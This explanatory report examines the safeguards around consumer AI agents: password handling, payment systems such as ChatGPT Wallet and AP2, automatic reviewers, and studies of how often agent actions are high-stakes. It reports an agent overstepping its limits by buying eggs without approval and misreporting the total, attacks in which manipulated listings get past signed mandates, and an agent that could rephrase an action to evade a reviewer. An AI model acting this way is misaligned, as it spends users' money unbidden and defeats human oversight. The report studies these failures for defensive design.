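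OpenAI moved Operator to a newer model, o3, on 23 May 2025. As before, the agent was supposed to refuse banking transactions and high-stakes decisions, according to an addendum describing the change (OpenAI, 2025). It became less likely to refuse acceptable requests by mistake, with the rate in OpenAI's test falling from 30% to 13%, so a user might have thought the rules had been loosened when they were still the same.

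OpenAI replaced Operator with ChatGPT agent on 17 July 2025. The announcement, *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025), again gave bank transfers as an example of a task the agent would refuse. The *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) also ruled out gambling and buying regulated goods.

OpenAI kept the ban on transfers, but the new agent followed it less reliably. In OpenAI's test, it refused 89% of high-stakes financial tasks, compared with 92% for the original Operator and 98% for the o3 version it replaced. OpenAI published these figures without explaining the drop.

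What happened to Operator's other bans is less clear. OpenAI's examples of financial tasks that ChatGPT agent should refuse do not include stock trading. The company did test whether the agent would refuse to make high-stakes decisions about housing, employment or credit "based on highly sensitive personal data", a condition that was not part of Operator's ban. The system card does not show whether OpenAI narrowed that ban or only tested one part of it.

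Restrictions on agents are less well documented for 2026. Meta's *Introducing Muse* describes approvals and technical barriers but does not name any task that Muse refuses. Meta may well have such rules, since a product announcement is unlikely to list them. It is also unclear whether dots refuse bank transfers or stock trades, so their wider powers are not evidence that OpenAI dropped either ban.

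### Who enters the password

Anthropic's 2024 guide advised developers to keep account logins from Claude "to prevent information theft". When OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, it made users type their own passwords for a similar reason. It said that the model did not need to see passwords and that keeping them from it was safer.

The agent in Atlas, released in October 2025, still could not use saved passwords, but it did not need them on sites where the user had already signed in.

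On 16 July 2026 the password manager 1Password released a browser integration that lets Claude use stored logins with the user's authorisation, without the user having to type them, according to PYMNTS's *1Password and Anthropic Bring Secure Credential Access to Claude* (2026). The integration does not share the password with the model, its memory or Anthropic's systems. In 1Password's examples, Claude redeems a user's credits on the audiobook service Audible or summarises a small business's revenue on the payments service Stripe. The integration was available first on Mac computers, and 1Password planned to extend it to payment cards.

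A technical safeguard replaced Anthropic's advice to avoid giving Claude logins. It addresses Anthropic's 2024 concern well, because a hostile web page cannot trick Claude into revealing a password that Claude has never seen. But Claude can still do whatever the login allows, and a business owner's Stripe login normally allows issuing refunds as well as viewing revenue.

Nancy Wang, 1Password's chief technology officer, said that Claude did not need to see one-time codes either. Websites often request these codes to check that the account's owner is present. If software can supply a code for an agent, a correct code is weaker evidence that the owner is there.

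Meta built a similar arrangement into Muse, which can use a person's credentials without seeing them. Muse securely stores even the passwords that people type into its browser, whereas OpenAI did not store those that users typed into ChatGPT agent's browser. Meta also planned to support 1Password so that Muse could use people's existing logins.

OpenAI gave dots a comparable power on 2 December 2026. According to Xcelcor's *ChatGPT dots can now sign in to websites for you* (2026), the dot asks to sign in, and the user checks the web address and approves a saved login. The dot then stays signed in until the session expires or the user clears the browser's cookies. OpenAI says that with 1Password, the model does not see the password.

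Companies still hold that the model should not see passwords, but they no longer require a person to type them. The user still gives approval at the start, but that approval covers later visits too. This was partly true of ChatGPT agent, which websites could keep signed in after a task ended. Staying signed in matters more for a dot, because it can return to the site on its own while doing other work.

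### Purchases and emails

Operator was allowed to shop from the start, including for groceries, as long as the user entered the card details and approved the order.

By 2026 users no longer had to enter their card each time. Meta's Muse can pay through Link, a digital wallet from Stripe, which creates a single-use card number and hides the real one. When Meta launched Muse in the UK in November 2026, users still had to approve each purchase separately, even if they had already connected a shop and saved a payment method, according to GeekRadar's *Meta launches Muse in the UK* (2026).

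OpenAI also requires approval for each purchase through ChatGPT Wallet, its payment system for dots. However, *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be ‘safe and easy to use’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company expects users to eventually hand over purchases entirely, within limits they set. That would loosen the approval requirement, but OpenAI has so far only announced it as a direction.

The rules for email changed in much the same way. Operator asked before sending a message and also required the user to watch it work. Muse lets users choose whether it can only read their email or also send it, and it is still supposed to check with them before sending anything.

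The range of tasks that lead up to these approvals has grown. Meta suggests using Muse to sell a car for more money or negotiate a lower bill. *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy* (Ortutay, 2026) also lists setting up a business. A bad car sale could cost far more than a bad grocery order. In its announcement, Meta bases approval on the type of action, such as sending an email, and describes no stricter check for larger deals.

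### Agents that work while the user is away

OpenAI kept watch mode in ChatGPT agent for sensitive sites such as email and banking, but wrote that it might revisit this as it improved other safeguards and learned from people's use of the product.

Meta's agent Muse keeps working after people close the app and returns when it needs approval or has news. Meta runs a second agent, the Sentinel, on the same virtual machine but keeps it separate from Muse. The Sentinel must approve anything Muse does before it can reach the internet, and it asks the user when necessary. Users can also see everything Muse has done and plans to do.

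The Sentinel does the job that a person did in watch mode. It can check every action and won't get bored, but it is also an AI system and could misjudge an unusual action that its user would have recognised as wrong. A record of past actions can help the user find such a mistake, though not always in time to reverse it.

OpenAI designed dots for continuous work too, introducing them on 29 September 2026 as "always-on agents" with their own computers. The safeguards listed in OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) include a separate check before dots act. It is unclear whether users must still watch a dot on sensitive sites, but constant supervision would defeat much of the purpose of an agent that works around the clock.

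When OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, it said it would keep adjusting how much oversight it required, to make the agent more useful while keeping it safe. It also said the agent's overall risk was higher than Operator's, despite stronger safeguards, because the agent had more tools and more people could use it.

The number of potential users has grown since then. Operator began with Pro subscribers in one country. By December 2026 dots were available to ChatGPT Plus subscribers worldwide, and OpenAI had turned them on by default for its Enterprise customers, according to OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*. Starting small had been a safeguard, because it let the company find problems while they could harm only a few people. OpenAI had said in January 2025 that it would expand access once it was confident that Operator was safe and usable at scale, so the wider release was a planned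 relaxation of that safeguard.

Agents have also begun to suggest tasks. A dot might find that a television its owner recently bought is now $300 cheaper, check the shop's price-match policy and, once the owner approves, start a refund request. Muse also makes unprompted suggestions, much like Instinct's offer to fill out the hotel booking form. The person setting up an agent may therefore not know what its tasks will be, which makes it harder to judge a deployment low-stakes by its task.

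Users now make some of the decisions that OpenAI made for Operator. People who use dots define what the agents may do on their own and can set their preferences through a feature called Custom Rules. A cautious user can restrict a dot tightly while another gives the same product much broader powers, so only one of them may have a low-stakes deployment.

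## How do agents pay, and what does a user's approval protect?

Banks and shops designed online payment on the assumption that a person clicks "buy". The click is some evidence that the customer wanted the item at that price. When an agent chooses the item and clicks the button, the shop needs some other sign that the customer agrees. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) and OpenAI's ChatGPT Wallet are two attempts to provide it. ChatGPT Wallet requires the user to approve each purchase. With AP2, the user can either do that or approve limits in advance and let the agent buy within them.

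### One purchase with ChatGPT Wallet

OpenAI released ChatGPT Wallet on 13 November 2026 for adults in the United States who subscribe to ChatGPT Pro. It built the wallet with American Express, Mastercard and Visa, and OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) calls it the first to combine hidden card details with a security check for every purchase. The user adds a card once. Suppose they then ask their dot to replace a broken coffee grinder. Pogorelec (2026), in *ChatGPT Wallet lets agents pay without seeing your card number*, and Constantin describe what happens next:

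1. The dot finds a grinder and prepares the order.
2. The user reviews the items, the total and the card that will pay.
3. The user approves the purchase with Face ID, a fingerprint or a similar check, which creates a record of what they allowed the dot to buy.
4. The card network issues a payment token, a substitute card number with its own security code and expiry date.
5. The dot pays with the token, and the charge appears on the user's real card.

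The agent and the shop receive a token instead of the real card number, so neither can leak the number. A criminal who breaks into the shop's systems, or who fools the agent with a prompt injection, could steal only the token. How much they could buy with it would depend on the restrictions the card network had attached.

The network issues the payment token only after the user approves, so an agent that doesn't ask for approval has no token and its payment fails. This is more reliable than training a model to ask.

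The review in step 2 is the defence against a wrong item or amount, and it works only if the user notices the mistake. A fingerprint shows that the user was there, but not that they read the order. Most people would notice a grinder priced at $900, but fewer would notice one made for another country's voltage.

The card's usual protections still apply to eligible disputes, such as one over a defective item. But if the agent buys a grinder that works and isn't the one the user had in mind, the user would probably have to return it under the shop's own policy, which the wallet doesn't change.

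OpenAI expects users to eventually hand over purchases entirely, and they could then set limits on spending, categories or time periods, according to *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* (Steele, 2026). OpenAI says it would add stronger safeguards to these advance approvals, including biometric checks and clear records. But users would approve the limits without seeing each order, so their approval could no longer catch a mistake such as a grinder with the wrong voltage.

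### Permissions signed in advance

AP2 already has a format for approving purchases in advance. The first version, from 2025, dealt mainly with purchases the user approves on the spot. Google added support for purchases made in the user's absence in version 0.2, released in April 2026. More than 60 companies backed the protocol at its launch, including American Express, Mastercard, PayPal and the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, according to PYMNTS's *Google Unveils a Payment Protocol for AI-Driven Commerce*.

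The protocol records the user's permission in mandates, digitally signed statements that other companies' software can check. A checkout mandate shows the shop what the agent may buy, and a payment mandate shows the card network and other payment companies what the agent may pay.

If the user is present, the shop signs a finished order and the user then approves that one order. Both mandates contain a hash of the order, a short code that would change if anyone altered it. An agent therefore can't get approval for a $40 grinder and use that approval to buy a $400 one.

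If the user will be absent, the procedure in AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* is different:

1. The agent drafts a set of limits, such as a maximum price and a list of shops.
2. The user reads and approves the limits on a screen controlled by ordinary software, without an AI model.
3. The user leaves. The agent puts together an order and signs it with its own digital key.
4. The shop and the payment companies check that the order fits the limits, again using ordinary software, and refuse it if it doesn't.

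*Agent Payments Protocol AP2*, a guide from the payments company Worldline, gives the example of a shopper who authorises an agent to buy a pair of limited-edition sneakers from a particular shop on the day of their release, provided the price is under €250.

AP2's designers treat the agent as a potential attacker, so other companies do the checking. The limits should hold even if the agent is confused, hijacked or misaligned. They therefore support the restriction argument much better than an instruction telling the agent not to overspend.

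Such limits could prevent some accidents. Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, in *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, imagine a user who asks an agent to buy supplies for a Japanese cheesecake. The agent buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan instead, and the user finds out too late for a refund. If the user had signed a mandate that covered only three grocery shops, the payment companies would have refused to pay the airline.

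But a €250 limit does not stop the agent from buying sneakers in the wrong size. AP2 does not specify how the agent should work out what the user wants before it drafts the limits. If the agent misunderstands the request, the user has to notice the mistake in the draft, just as a ChatGPT Wallet user has to notice it in the order.

An attacker can exploit the same gap. In *Beyond the Mandate*, Aviv, Gandhi and colleagues (2026) found that a purchase with valid signatures may not reflect the user's intent if someone has manipulated the information the agent relied on, such as a product listing. The signatures would show only that nobody changed the order after it was signed. Aviv and colleagues could find no complete public deployment of AP2, so they built their own test system. Their work therefore shows that such attacks are possible, but not how common they would be.

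### Payments that nobody can reverse

If a user disputes a card charge, the bank may return the money. With cryptocurrencies such as Bitcoin, generally no bank or card company can cancel a payment once the network has confirmed it, so the user gets the money back only if the recipient chooses to return it. AP2 works with any payment method, including ones that send money directly to the shop. Its signed records could help a user prove that a cryptocurrency payment was a mistake, but they could not reverse the payment.

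When a user pays in cryptocurrency, there is no card number to steal, and the shop can't add charges later because it receives only what the user's wallet sends. But an agent that holds the wallet's private key, the secret code that authorises payments, can usually spend everything in the wallet, as can a thief who steals the key. A user could keep only $50 in the wallet, which would limit the loss to $50 without relying on anyone else to enforce it.

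Agents have also had trouble with the addresses that identify who gets the money. When OpenAI tested Operator, it found that the model almost always read long strings, such as Bitcoin addresses, from the screen instead of copying and pasting them, and made mistakes. Bitcoin addresses have a built-in check that catches nearly all such errors, so the payment would normally fail, but the check can't catch a valid address that belongs to a thief.

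Whether an agent counts as low-stakes under Christiano's test depends partly on whether its payments can be reversed. A mistaken $100 card payment that the bank will refund adds little to his *ρ*, the most that one decision can matter, while the same payment in Bitcoin may add the full $100.

The main designs protect against different things:

| Payment method | Stolen card number | Wrong item | Wrong amount |
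|---|---|---|---|
| Card saved at a shop where the agent is signed in | The agent may never see the number but can still spend with it | Depends on the agent asking first | Depends on the agent asking first; the bank may refund some charges |
| ChatGPT Wallet | The agent and the shop never receive the real number | The user can catch it in the order | The user can catch it in the total |
| AP2 with the user absent | The agent receives a payment credential of limited scope | The shop refuses items outside the signed limits | Payment companies refuse amounts outside the signed limits |
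| Cryptocurrency | No card, but a stolen key exposes the wallet | No check of its own | No check of its own and no reversal |

### When every purchase is within its limit

A limit on each purchase can still leave the user with a bill they didn't want. Suppose someone plans to spend about $400 a month on groceries and lets an agent reorder whatever is running low from any of three shops, with a limit of $80 an order. The agent follows these instructions and places 12 orders in the first month at an average of $65, for a total of $780.

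The total is $780, nearly twice what the user intended. Yet every order was under $80, came from a permitted shop and contained only groceries. A company checking the orders one at a time would have had no reason to refuse any.

AP2's *Payment Mandate* specification distinguishes an amount range, which applies to each payment, from a budget, which limits the total when an agent may use the same permission repeatedly. With a $400 budget, the agent could place six $65 orders, for a total of $390. The payment companies would refuse a seventh because it would bring the total to $455.

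The user also has to know what the budget covers. The payments company Dakota warns in its documentation that if each recipient has a separate budget, adding a recipient raises the total an agent can spend, even though the amounts the user already approved haven't changed. In the grocery example, a budget of $400 for each of the three shops would allow $1,200 a month. Dakota therefore requires an overall ceiling before anyone can add a recipient to an existing permission. A similar problem could arise if the user signed separate permissions for groceries, takeaway meals and household goods, each with a sensible budget.

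Having the user approve every order might not solve the problem. They would see 12 reasonable orders on 12 different days, and would have to add up the spending themselves unless the approval screen showed the month's total.

In Christiano's terms, the $80 limit caps how much one decision can matter, while the budget caps the damage from all the decisions the agent makes before the user looks at the bill. Whether an agent with an $80 limit is low-stakes therefore also depends on how often it can spend that amount.

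### How often agents ask before acting

ChatGPT Wallet withholds the means of payment until the user approves. Most confirmations are weaker because they depend on the model to stop and ask. OpenAI measured how reliably its early agents did this.

OpenAI tested the original Operator on 607 tasks in 20 categories of risky action, such as making purchases and sending emails. Operator asked for confirmation in an average of 92% of the cases that required it, and OpenAI estimated that confirmations reduced the risk from the model's mistakes by about 90%. When OpenAI repeated the test in May 2025 with the o3 version, the confirmation rate rose to 94%, and the model asked for confirmation before every financial transaction in the test.

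Refusal rates were similar. The original Operator refused 94% of bank transactions and other high-stakes tasks. It also refused 97% of requests to carry out illicit activities or buy regulated goods, and the o3 version refused all of them. But ChatGPT agent scored lower on financial tasks, so progress was not steady.

These figures are well over a year old and shouldn't be applied to dots or Muse, but they give a sense of scale. An agent that should ask for confirmation 50 times a month, and does so 94% of the time, will skip about three confirmations a month. That may be tolerable for grocery orders, but much less so if one of the three was for an irreversible action with serious consequences.

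Even when the agent asks for approval, the user may not have enough information to answer. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user tells Operator to delete every email with a certain label. Operator replies that it has selected those emails and asks whether to proceed. If it has selected the wrong ones, its message will be the same, and the user will find the mistake only by checking the browser window.

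### The egg purchase

In February 2025 a Washington Post columnist described how Operator had bought eggs without asking. According to the account, which the NZ Herald republished, the columnist gave Operator an address and asked it only to look for the cheapest dozen eggs available for delivery. Operator needed to sign in to grocery delivery services to compare prices, so the columnist provided the logins without thinking about the credit cards saved in those accounts.

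Operator first found eggs for $5.99 on Mercato, a site with a $20 minimum order. The columnist said it could add more eggs to see the final price, but Operator moved on to another site, Instacart. The columnist walked away from the computer, and a few minutes later the credit card's app sent an alert about a purchase.

Operator bought a dozen eggs for $13.19. A tip, a priority fee and charges for delivery, service and a bag brought the total to about $31. Operator reported the total as $19.68, probably because Instacart's checkout page obscured some of the fees.

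OpenAI acknowledged that Operator had fallen short of its safeguards. It said it was investigating why Operator "occasionally doesn't send confirmations" and had begun tightening the requirements. The perfect score on financial transactions came three months later, so OpenAI may have largely fixed this fault. But a perfect test score is no guarantee, as OpenAI had cautioned when it published Operator's refusal rates.

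The columnist called the purchase a relatively low-stakes failure, which is fair, since it cost $31. The task itself was even more minor, because finding a price should cost nothing. Operator could spend money only because the login it needed for the search also let it use a saved card.

ChatGPT Wallet's security check covers only payments that go through the wallet. It would have stopped the purchase if Operator had needed a token to pay, but Operator didn't need one because Instacart already had a card on file.

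A confirmation might not have been enough either. If Operator had asked the columnist to approve an order for $19.68, the columnist might have agreed and still been charged $31. AP2 addresses this by having the shop sign the order, so that the user's approval covers the shop's total, not the agent's reading of the page.

### Automatic reviewers

Agents could prevent such surprises by asking the user about everything, but Gomes and McPeak write in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* that people stop reading carefully after enough repeated prompts. Their company, Cursor, makes software in which agents write and run code, and a single task can involve many actions.

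Simple arithmetic shows the trade-off. If an agent asks about a fraction *a* of its harmful actions, and the user recognises a fraction *n* of those as harmful, confirmation prevents *a* × *n* of them. The following numbers are invented for illustration:

| Arrangement | Harmful actions the user is asked about | Share of those the user recognises | Harmful actions prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask about every action | 100% | 50%, because the user is tired | 50% |
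| Ask only about actions that seem risky | 80% | 90% | 72% |
| Ask very rarely | 20% | 95% | 19% |

Asking users for approval less often can therefore make an agent safer, if something else is good at spotting the risky actions. Cursor uses a second AI model for this. Its Auto-review feature, now the default for new users, checks an agent's proposed action before it runs.

Many actions never reach the reviewer, because they are on a list of permitted commands or run in a sandbox. For the rest, the reviewer considers what the user asked for and how much harm a mistake could do. It can also open files, since a command to run a script doesn't show what the script does. If the reviewer blocks an action, it tells the agent why, and the agent can often find a safer way to continue without interrupting the user.

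Cursor tested the reviewer on 6,122 labelled examples from about 12 hours of its own developers' work. It added artificial cases of rarer dangers, such as an agent reading secrets or changing live data. It also ran the same cases repeatedly. If the reviewer allowed an action six times and blocked it four, Cursor took this as a sign that the reviewer's instructions were unclear.

Gomes and McPeak report that the reviewer blocks about 4% of the actions it examines, and that only about 7% of chats include any interruption. Some of Cursor's business customers had previously seen about 40% of actions blocked. The reviewer is therefore much less annoying than the alternative, but these figures don't show that it is safer, because a reviewer that missed every dangerous action would also rarely interrupt people. Gomes and McPeak do not publish the share of dangerous actions the reviewer lets through,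 which would settle whether it is safer.

Explaining each block to the agent helps if the agent made an honest mistake. It is riskier if the agent is misaligned or following an attacker's instructions. The explanation might then help it find a version of the same action that the reviewer will accept, and the user might never hear about the first attempt.

A reviewer of this kind would have had a good chance of stopping the egg purchase, because the columnist had asked Operator to find eggs and it was about to buy them. The grocery orders would be harder to catch, because each $65 order is just what the user asked for. A reviewer that judged them one at a time would approve all 12.

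## How much of what agents do is high-stakes?

Only a small share of what agents do seems to be high-stakes, according to two large studies from early 2026. The UK AI Security Institute published Stein's study of 177,436 tools that developers had made for agents. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers 998,481 tool calls.

The first study covers what agents could do with the tools people download, and the second covers what agents built on Claude actually did. The researchers in both studies had to estimate the stakes indirectly because they could not follow each action to its consequences.

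### How the institute sorted the tools

Stein searched GitHub and Smithery, a directory of MCP servers, for published servers and kept 19,388 after removing duplicates, unpopular entries and pages that were only documentation.

The AI model Claude Sonnet 4.5 labelled every tool on the servers as a perception, reasoning or action tool. It also labelled the environment each server gave access to as narrow (such as one company's booking system) or general (such as the open web). People with advanced degrees in machine learning labelled samples without seeing the model's answers. They agreed with 81% of its perception, reasoning and action labels, but only 72% of its narrow and general labels.

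Stein estimated how much people used the tools by counting downloads from NPM and PyPI, two online libraries that programmers install software from. Download figures were available for about a fifth of the servers.

| Measure | Earlier figure | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Action tools as a share of downloads | 27% (November 2024) | 65% |
| General-purpose tools as a share of downloads | 41% (November 2024) | 50% |
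| Servers that can make payments | 47 (January 2025) | 1,578 |
| Public tools | About 4,900 (January 2025) | About 177,000 |
| Downloads per month | About 80,000 (January 2025) | About 14 million |

The institute's blog post about Stein's paper gives 24% for the first figure and a count of just over 1,200 payment servers, though that count stops in January 2026.

Action tools' share of downloads grew mainly because developers downloaded more tools that control a browser or a whole computer. The share grew even more among servers published by registered companies, from 21% to 71%. Of the general-purpose servers downloaded, 94% had some ability to act, whereas 95% of downloaded perception tools worked in narrow environments. Agents therefore often act through tools whose possible uses no developer has listed in advance.

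The number of payment servers grew about 34-fold, roughly in line with the 36-fold growth in public tools overall. Payment servers made up about 8% of all the servers in the study.

The kind of payment matters too. Stein distinguished between servers that only show invoices, those that create a payment link, those that pay through a company such as Stripe, and those that send money directly. Tools that send cryptocurrency directly were becoming more common. The institute was working with the Bank of England, and one worry among financial regulators is that agents could make many of these payments with little oversight and few ways to reverse them.

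### How a survey of jobs became a measure of stakes

Stein had no record of what happened when agents used the tools, and so estimated the stakes from the jobs the tools could help with. The estimate relies on O*NET, a database of occupations run by the US Department of Labor:

1. The AI model matched each tool to the most suitable of 18,796 work tasks in the database.
2. Existing tables linked that task to one or more occupations.
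3. Each occupation already had a score from a survey, which asked workers how their decisions usually affect other people, or their employer's image, reputation or finances.
4. On a scale from 0 to 100, a score below 50 counted as low-stakes, 50 to 75 as medium-stakes and above 75 as high-stakes.

Most action tools supported medium-stakes occupations, such as computer systems administration. Software development and other IT work accounted for 67% of all tools and 90% of server downloads.

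High-stakes financial occupations were an exception, with more action tools than expected from the overall pattern. Elsewhere, Stein found servers for managing medication, filing taxes, navigating drones and generating legal documents, but relatively few of them.

Even in high-stakes occupations, the tools usually handled the less serious parts of the job. Medical tools, for example, could process images but not authorise prescriptions. But the study covered only public tools, and a hospital or bank has little reason to publish a powerful tool it builds for its own agents. Stein therefore treats the count of high-stakes tools as a minimum.

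### Why "medium-stakes" is not very reassuring

The average occupation is medium-stakes on this scale. Singulariki's *Impact of Decisions on Co-workers or Company Results*, a web page that presents O*NET data, shows an average of 3.78 across 894 occupations on the survey's 1-to-5 scale, which is about 70 when converted to a 0-to-100 scale. Saying that most action tools support medium-stakes work is therefore close to saying that they support ordinary work.

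Stein calls the scores' absolute values "meaningless and imprecise". The scores are more useful for comparing occupations, but they explained only about 3% of the variation in how many action tools occupations had.

A more basic problem is that actions within the same occupation can have different stakes. A systems administrator might restart a printer or delete a customer database, and a tool for either task could get the same score. The survey also covers the usual results of decisions, whereas Christiano's *ρ*, the most that a single decision can matter, depends on the worst result a job allows, which most workers rarely or never cause.

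Some of the ratings are debatable for other reasons. Among its examples of action tools, the study rates one that grades students in bulk and uploads course materials as low-stakes, and one that manages permissions in a digital workspace and sends emails as high-stakes. A wrong grade could matter more than most emails, at least to a student who needs good grades to get into university.

The occupational scores are least informative for general-purpose tools, because the model had to match each tool to a single task. The same browser tool could test a website, book a hotel or open a bank account. Stein acknowledges that the method cannot meaningfully classify what agents do with such tools, which made up half of all downloads by February 2026.

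### What a download means

Download counts also don't directly measure use. Installing a server for a coding agent on a new virtual machine can count as a download, even if the agent never calls the server's tools. The figures leave out many servers that companies host online and the ready-made connections that people switch on in a chat app. Stein says the data may mostly show which tools developers are trying out, rather than which ones they rely on.

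The study also counts each download of a server as one use of every tool on it. Suppose a calendar server has four tools for reading events and six for changing them. Someone who installs it only to check their appointments adds four uses to the perception total and six to the action total.

The results depend heavily on a few servers. On NPM, the most popular 1% of servers (13 of them) accounted for 79% of downloads. If the AI model mislabelled one of those, the overall shares could change noticeably.

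Stein compared the downloads with Smithery's records of use, which include servers hosted online. IT tools made up about 80% of uses there, compared with 90% of downloads, so the download data seem to overrepresent developers somewhat, but the two sources don't give completely different pictures. The data reasonably support the conclusion that tools for acting became much more popular, but not that 65% of what agents do is action.

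This kind of monitoring may also become harder. The share of new servers whose developers had visibly used AI coding tools rose from 6% in January 2025 to 62% in February 2026. If agents begin to write their own unpublished tools as needed, counting public tools will no longer reveal much.

### Anthropic's sample of tool calls

Anthropic had data closer to actual use. It took a random sample of tool calls from its public API, the service through which other companies' software uses Claude. Claude then classified each call based on the call itself and its context, including the developer's instructions and the conversation so far.

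| What Claude inferred about the call | Share | Approximate number in the sample |
|---|---|---|
| The agent had at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or required approval | 80% | 799,000 |
| A human was involved in some way | 73% | 729,000 |
| The action was irreversible | 0.8% | 8,000 |

The last percentage sounds tiny, but it amounts to a considerable number of irreversible actions. That number comes from only a sample, so the total for agents built on Claude must have been larger.

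But an irreversible action can still be minor. Anthropic's example is an email to a customer, which can't be unsent but rarely does much harm. Many of the 8,000 actions may have been equally minor, so 0.8% is not an estimate of the share that were high-stakes.

We can't tell from the three percentages how many of the irreversible actions a person had approved. About 270,000 calls had no apparent human involvement, more than enough to include every irreversible action in the sample. But people may have approved nearly all the irreversible actions, since developers have good reason to require approval where mistakes are permanent.

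### How the sample can make agents look safer

Anthropic sampled calls rather than agents or tasks, so agents that make many calls dominate the results. Suppose a coding agent makes 500 reversible edits while a bookkeeping agent looks up four invoices and then sends one irreversible payment. Only one of the 505 calls (about 0.2%) is irreversible, but one of the two agents has taken an irreversible action.

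Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the calls, and it often involves long runs of edits that a programmer can undo. If agents take on more work in sales or finance, the share of irreversible actions could rise even if no agent becomes more reckless.

A low percentage of irreversible calls can also make a whole task sound much less risky than it is. If every call had a 0.8% chance of being irreversible, an agent that made 100 calls would have a 55% chance of taking at least one irreversible action. In practice, some agents never take irreversible actions and others take them constantly, so the average describes neither kind.

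Anthropic says it had to analyse each call in isolation and could not reconstruct longer sequences, so actions that were harmful only in combination would each have appeared harmless. It also left out groups of similar actions that involved too few calls or customers, partly to protect privacy. The published examples would therefore not include an unusual and dangerous use by a single customer.

Claude had to infer the classifications from context and could not tell real actions from tests. Several of the groups with the highest risk scores appeared to be security evaluations, which could make agents look more dangerous than they are, so the errors do not all understate the risk.

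### Why cryptocurrency trading scored 2.2

Claude also gave each call two scores from 1 to 10. A risk score of 1 meant that nothing would follow if the action went wrong, and 10 meant that it could cause substantial harm. A low autonomy score meant that the agent was following explicit instructions, and a high one that it was working independently. Anthropic grouped similar calls and published some of the averages:

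| Type of action | Average risk | Average autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Adding disguised backdoors that steal access keys | 6.0 | 8.0 |
| Moving sodium and other reactive chemicals in a laboratory | 4.8 | 2.9 |
| Retrieving patients' medical records | 4.4 | 3.2 |
| Installing fixes on live web applications | 3.6 | 4.8 |
| Trading cryptocurrency for profit | 2.2 | 7.7 |
| Sending meeting reminders | 1.7 | 7.6 |

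Autonomous cryptocurrency trading scored only half a point higher for risk than sending meeting reminders. That gap seems far too small, since a trading agent can lose its owner's money in transactions that generally can't be reversed. Anthropic calls the scores comparative indicators rather than precise measurements, but these two are strange even as a comparison.

There are several possible explanations. The trades may have been simulated, as the company could not tell whether anyone carried them out. The sums may have been small. The average may also have hidden dangerous calls among routine ones. If an agent checks prices nine times, at a risk of 1 each, and then makes one trade at a risk of 10, the average is 1.9.

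Other ways of scoring put trading near the top. *Recursive Governance* (2026), a paper on managing the risks of agents, sorts tools into four classes of severity. The highest class, with a weight of 5, is for tools that make irreversible changes, including trade execution and wire transfers. A tool that only reads a company's internal data has a weight of 0.5. The weights depend on what a tool can do, not on how carefully an agent uses it.

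Adding up the weights is also a problem, because ten tools for reading internal data would have a total weight of 5, the same as one tool for wire transfers. An agent that could only read data might then look as dangerous as one that could empty a bank account. *Recursive Governance* therefore uses a formula that limits how much a large number of tools can add, instead of a simple sum.

*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) scores whole agents rather than individual actions. One hypothetical agent uses MCP tools while a person supervises it without approving every step. It averages 2.08 across all the risk categories, but the framework rates it as high-risk because it scores 3 both for how many systems it can reach and for how many routes its data could escape by.

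These frameworks are proposals, and their weights and ratings aren't based on counts of actual losses. If a company rated every agent with outside tools as high-risk, the label might also be useless for deciding which agents to check first. But the frameworks let one dangerous ability outweigh many harmless ones, which is necessary when assessing the worst an agent could do. With an average, every harmless call an agent makes lowers its risk score.

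### How much people supervise their agents

The estimate that a human was involved in 73% of calls is probably too high. When Anthropic checked Claude's classifications by hand, Claude was nearly always right when it labeled a call as having no human involved, but it sometimes labeled a call as having human involvement when there was none. For example, an agent that moderates comments reads text from people who are not supervising it. However, some customers may have had staff review the results later, which Anthropic could not observe.

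People were less involved in complex work. Claude found some human involvement in 87% of calls for the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, and in 67% of calls for highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler or finding unknown security flaws without help. Complex tasks are not always high-stakes, but finding security flaws is both complex and high-stakes.

Anthropic suggests that approving each step becomes impractical when there are many steps, and that complex tasks may come from experienced users, who tend to give agents more freedom. Anthropic had better evidence about experience from Claude Code, its coding agent, where it could follow whole sessions. People who had used Claude Code fewer than 50 times let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, which rose to over 40% by their 750th session.

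Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. (A turn is a stretch of work between one stop and the next.) Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each action in advance to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong. It concludes that rules requiring a person to approve every action would cause friction without necessarily making agents safer.

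Claude's own analysis of why people interrupted it makes the interruptions less convincing as evidence of safety. It attributed 32% of them, the largest share, to users supplying missing technical information or correcting Claude, and another 17% to Claude being slow, stuck or doing too much. Some corrections may have prevented harm, but many of these users were probably just trying to get their work done.

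Long stretches of unsupervised work were still rare. Half of all turns lasted less than about 45 seconds. But the longest one in a thousand grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. An agent can do a lot in 45 minutes, and a user who is away cannot interrupt it.

Claude also stopped on its own, and it asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. About 11% of its stops were to get approval before acting, and another 12% were to request missing credentials or access. Asking for a login gives the user a chance to refuse, but if the user agrees, the agent can take more kinds of action.

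Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, doubt that a person's presence guarantees useful supervision. Like Gomes and McPeak, they warn that repeated prompts wear down users' attention, a problem they call "approval fatigue". An agent also produces plans, tool calls and results faster than anyone can review them. They draw on decades of automation research to argue that people who rely on an automated system gradually lose the skills needed to catch its mistakes.

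One study that Mitchell and colleagues cite found that experienced programmers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. The experienced users in Anthropic's data might therefore be supervising less well, even though they interrupt more. Mitchell and colleagues argue a position and do not measure how often supervision fails, so their paper cannot show what fraction of the 73% was supervised effectively. It does give a good reason not to count all of those calls as safe.

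### What later figures add

Both studies used data from before Meta released Muse and OpenAI released dots, so they provide little evidence about agents that run errands for the general public.

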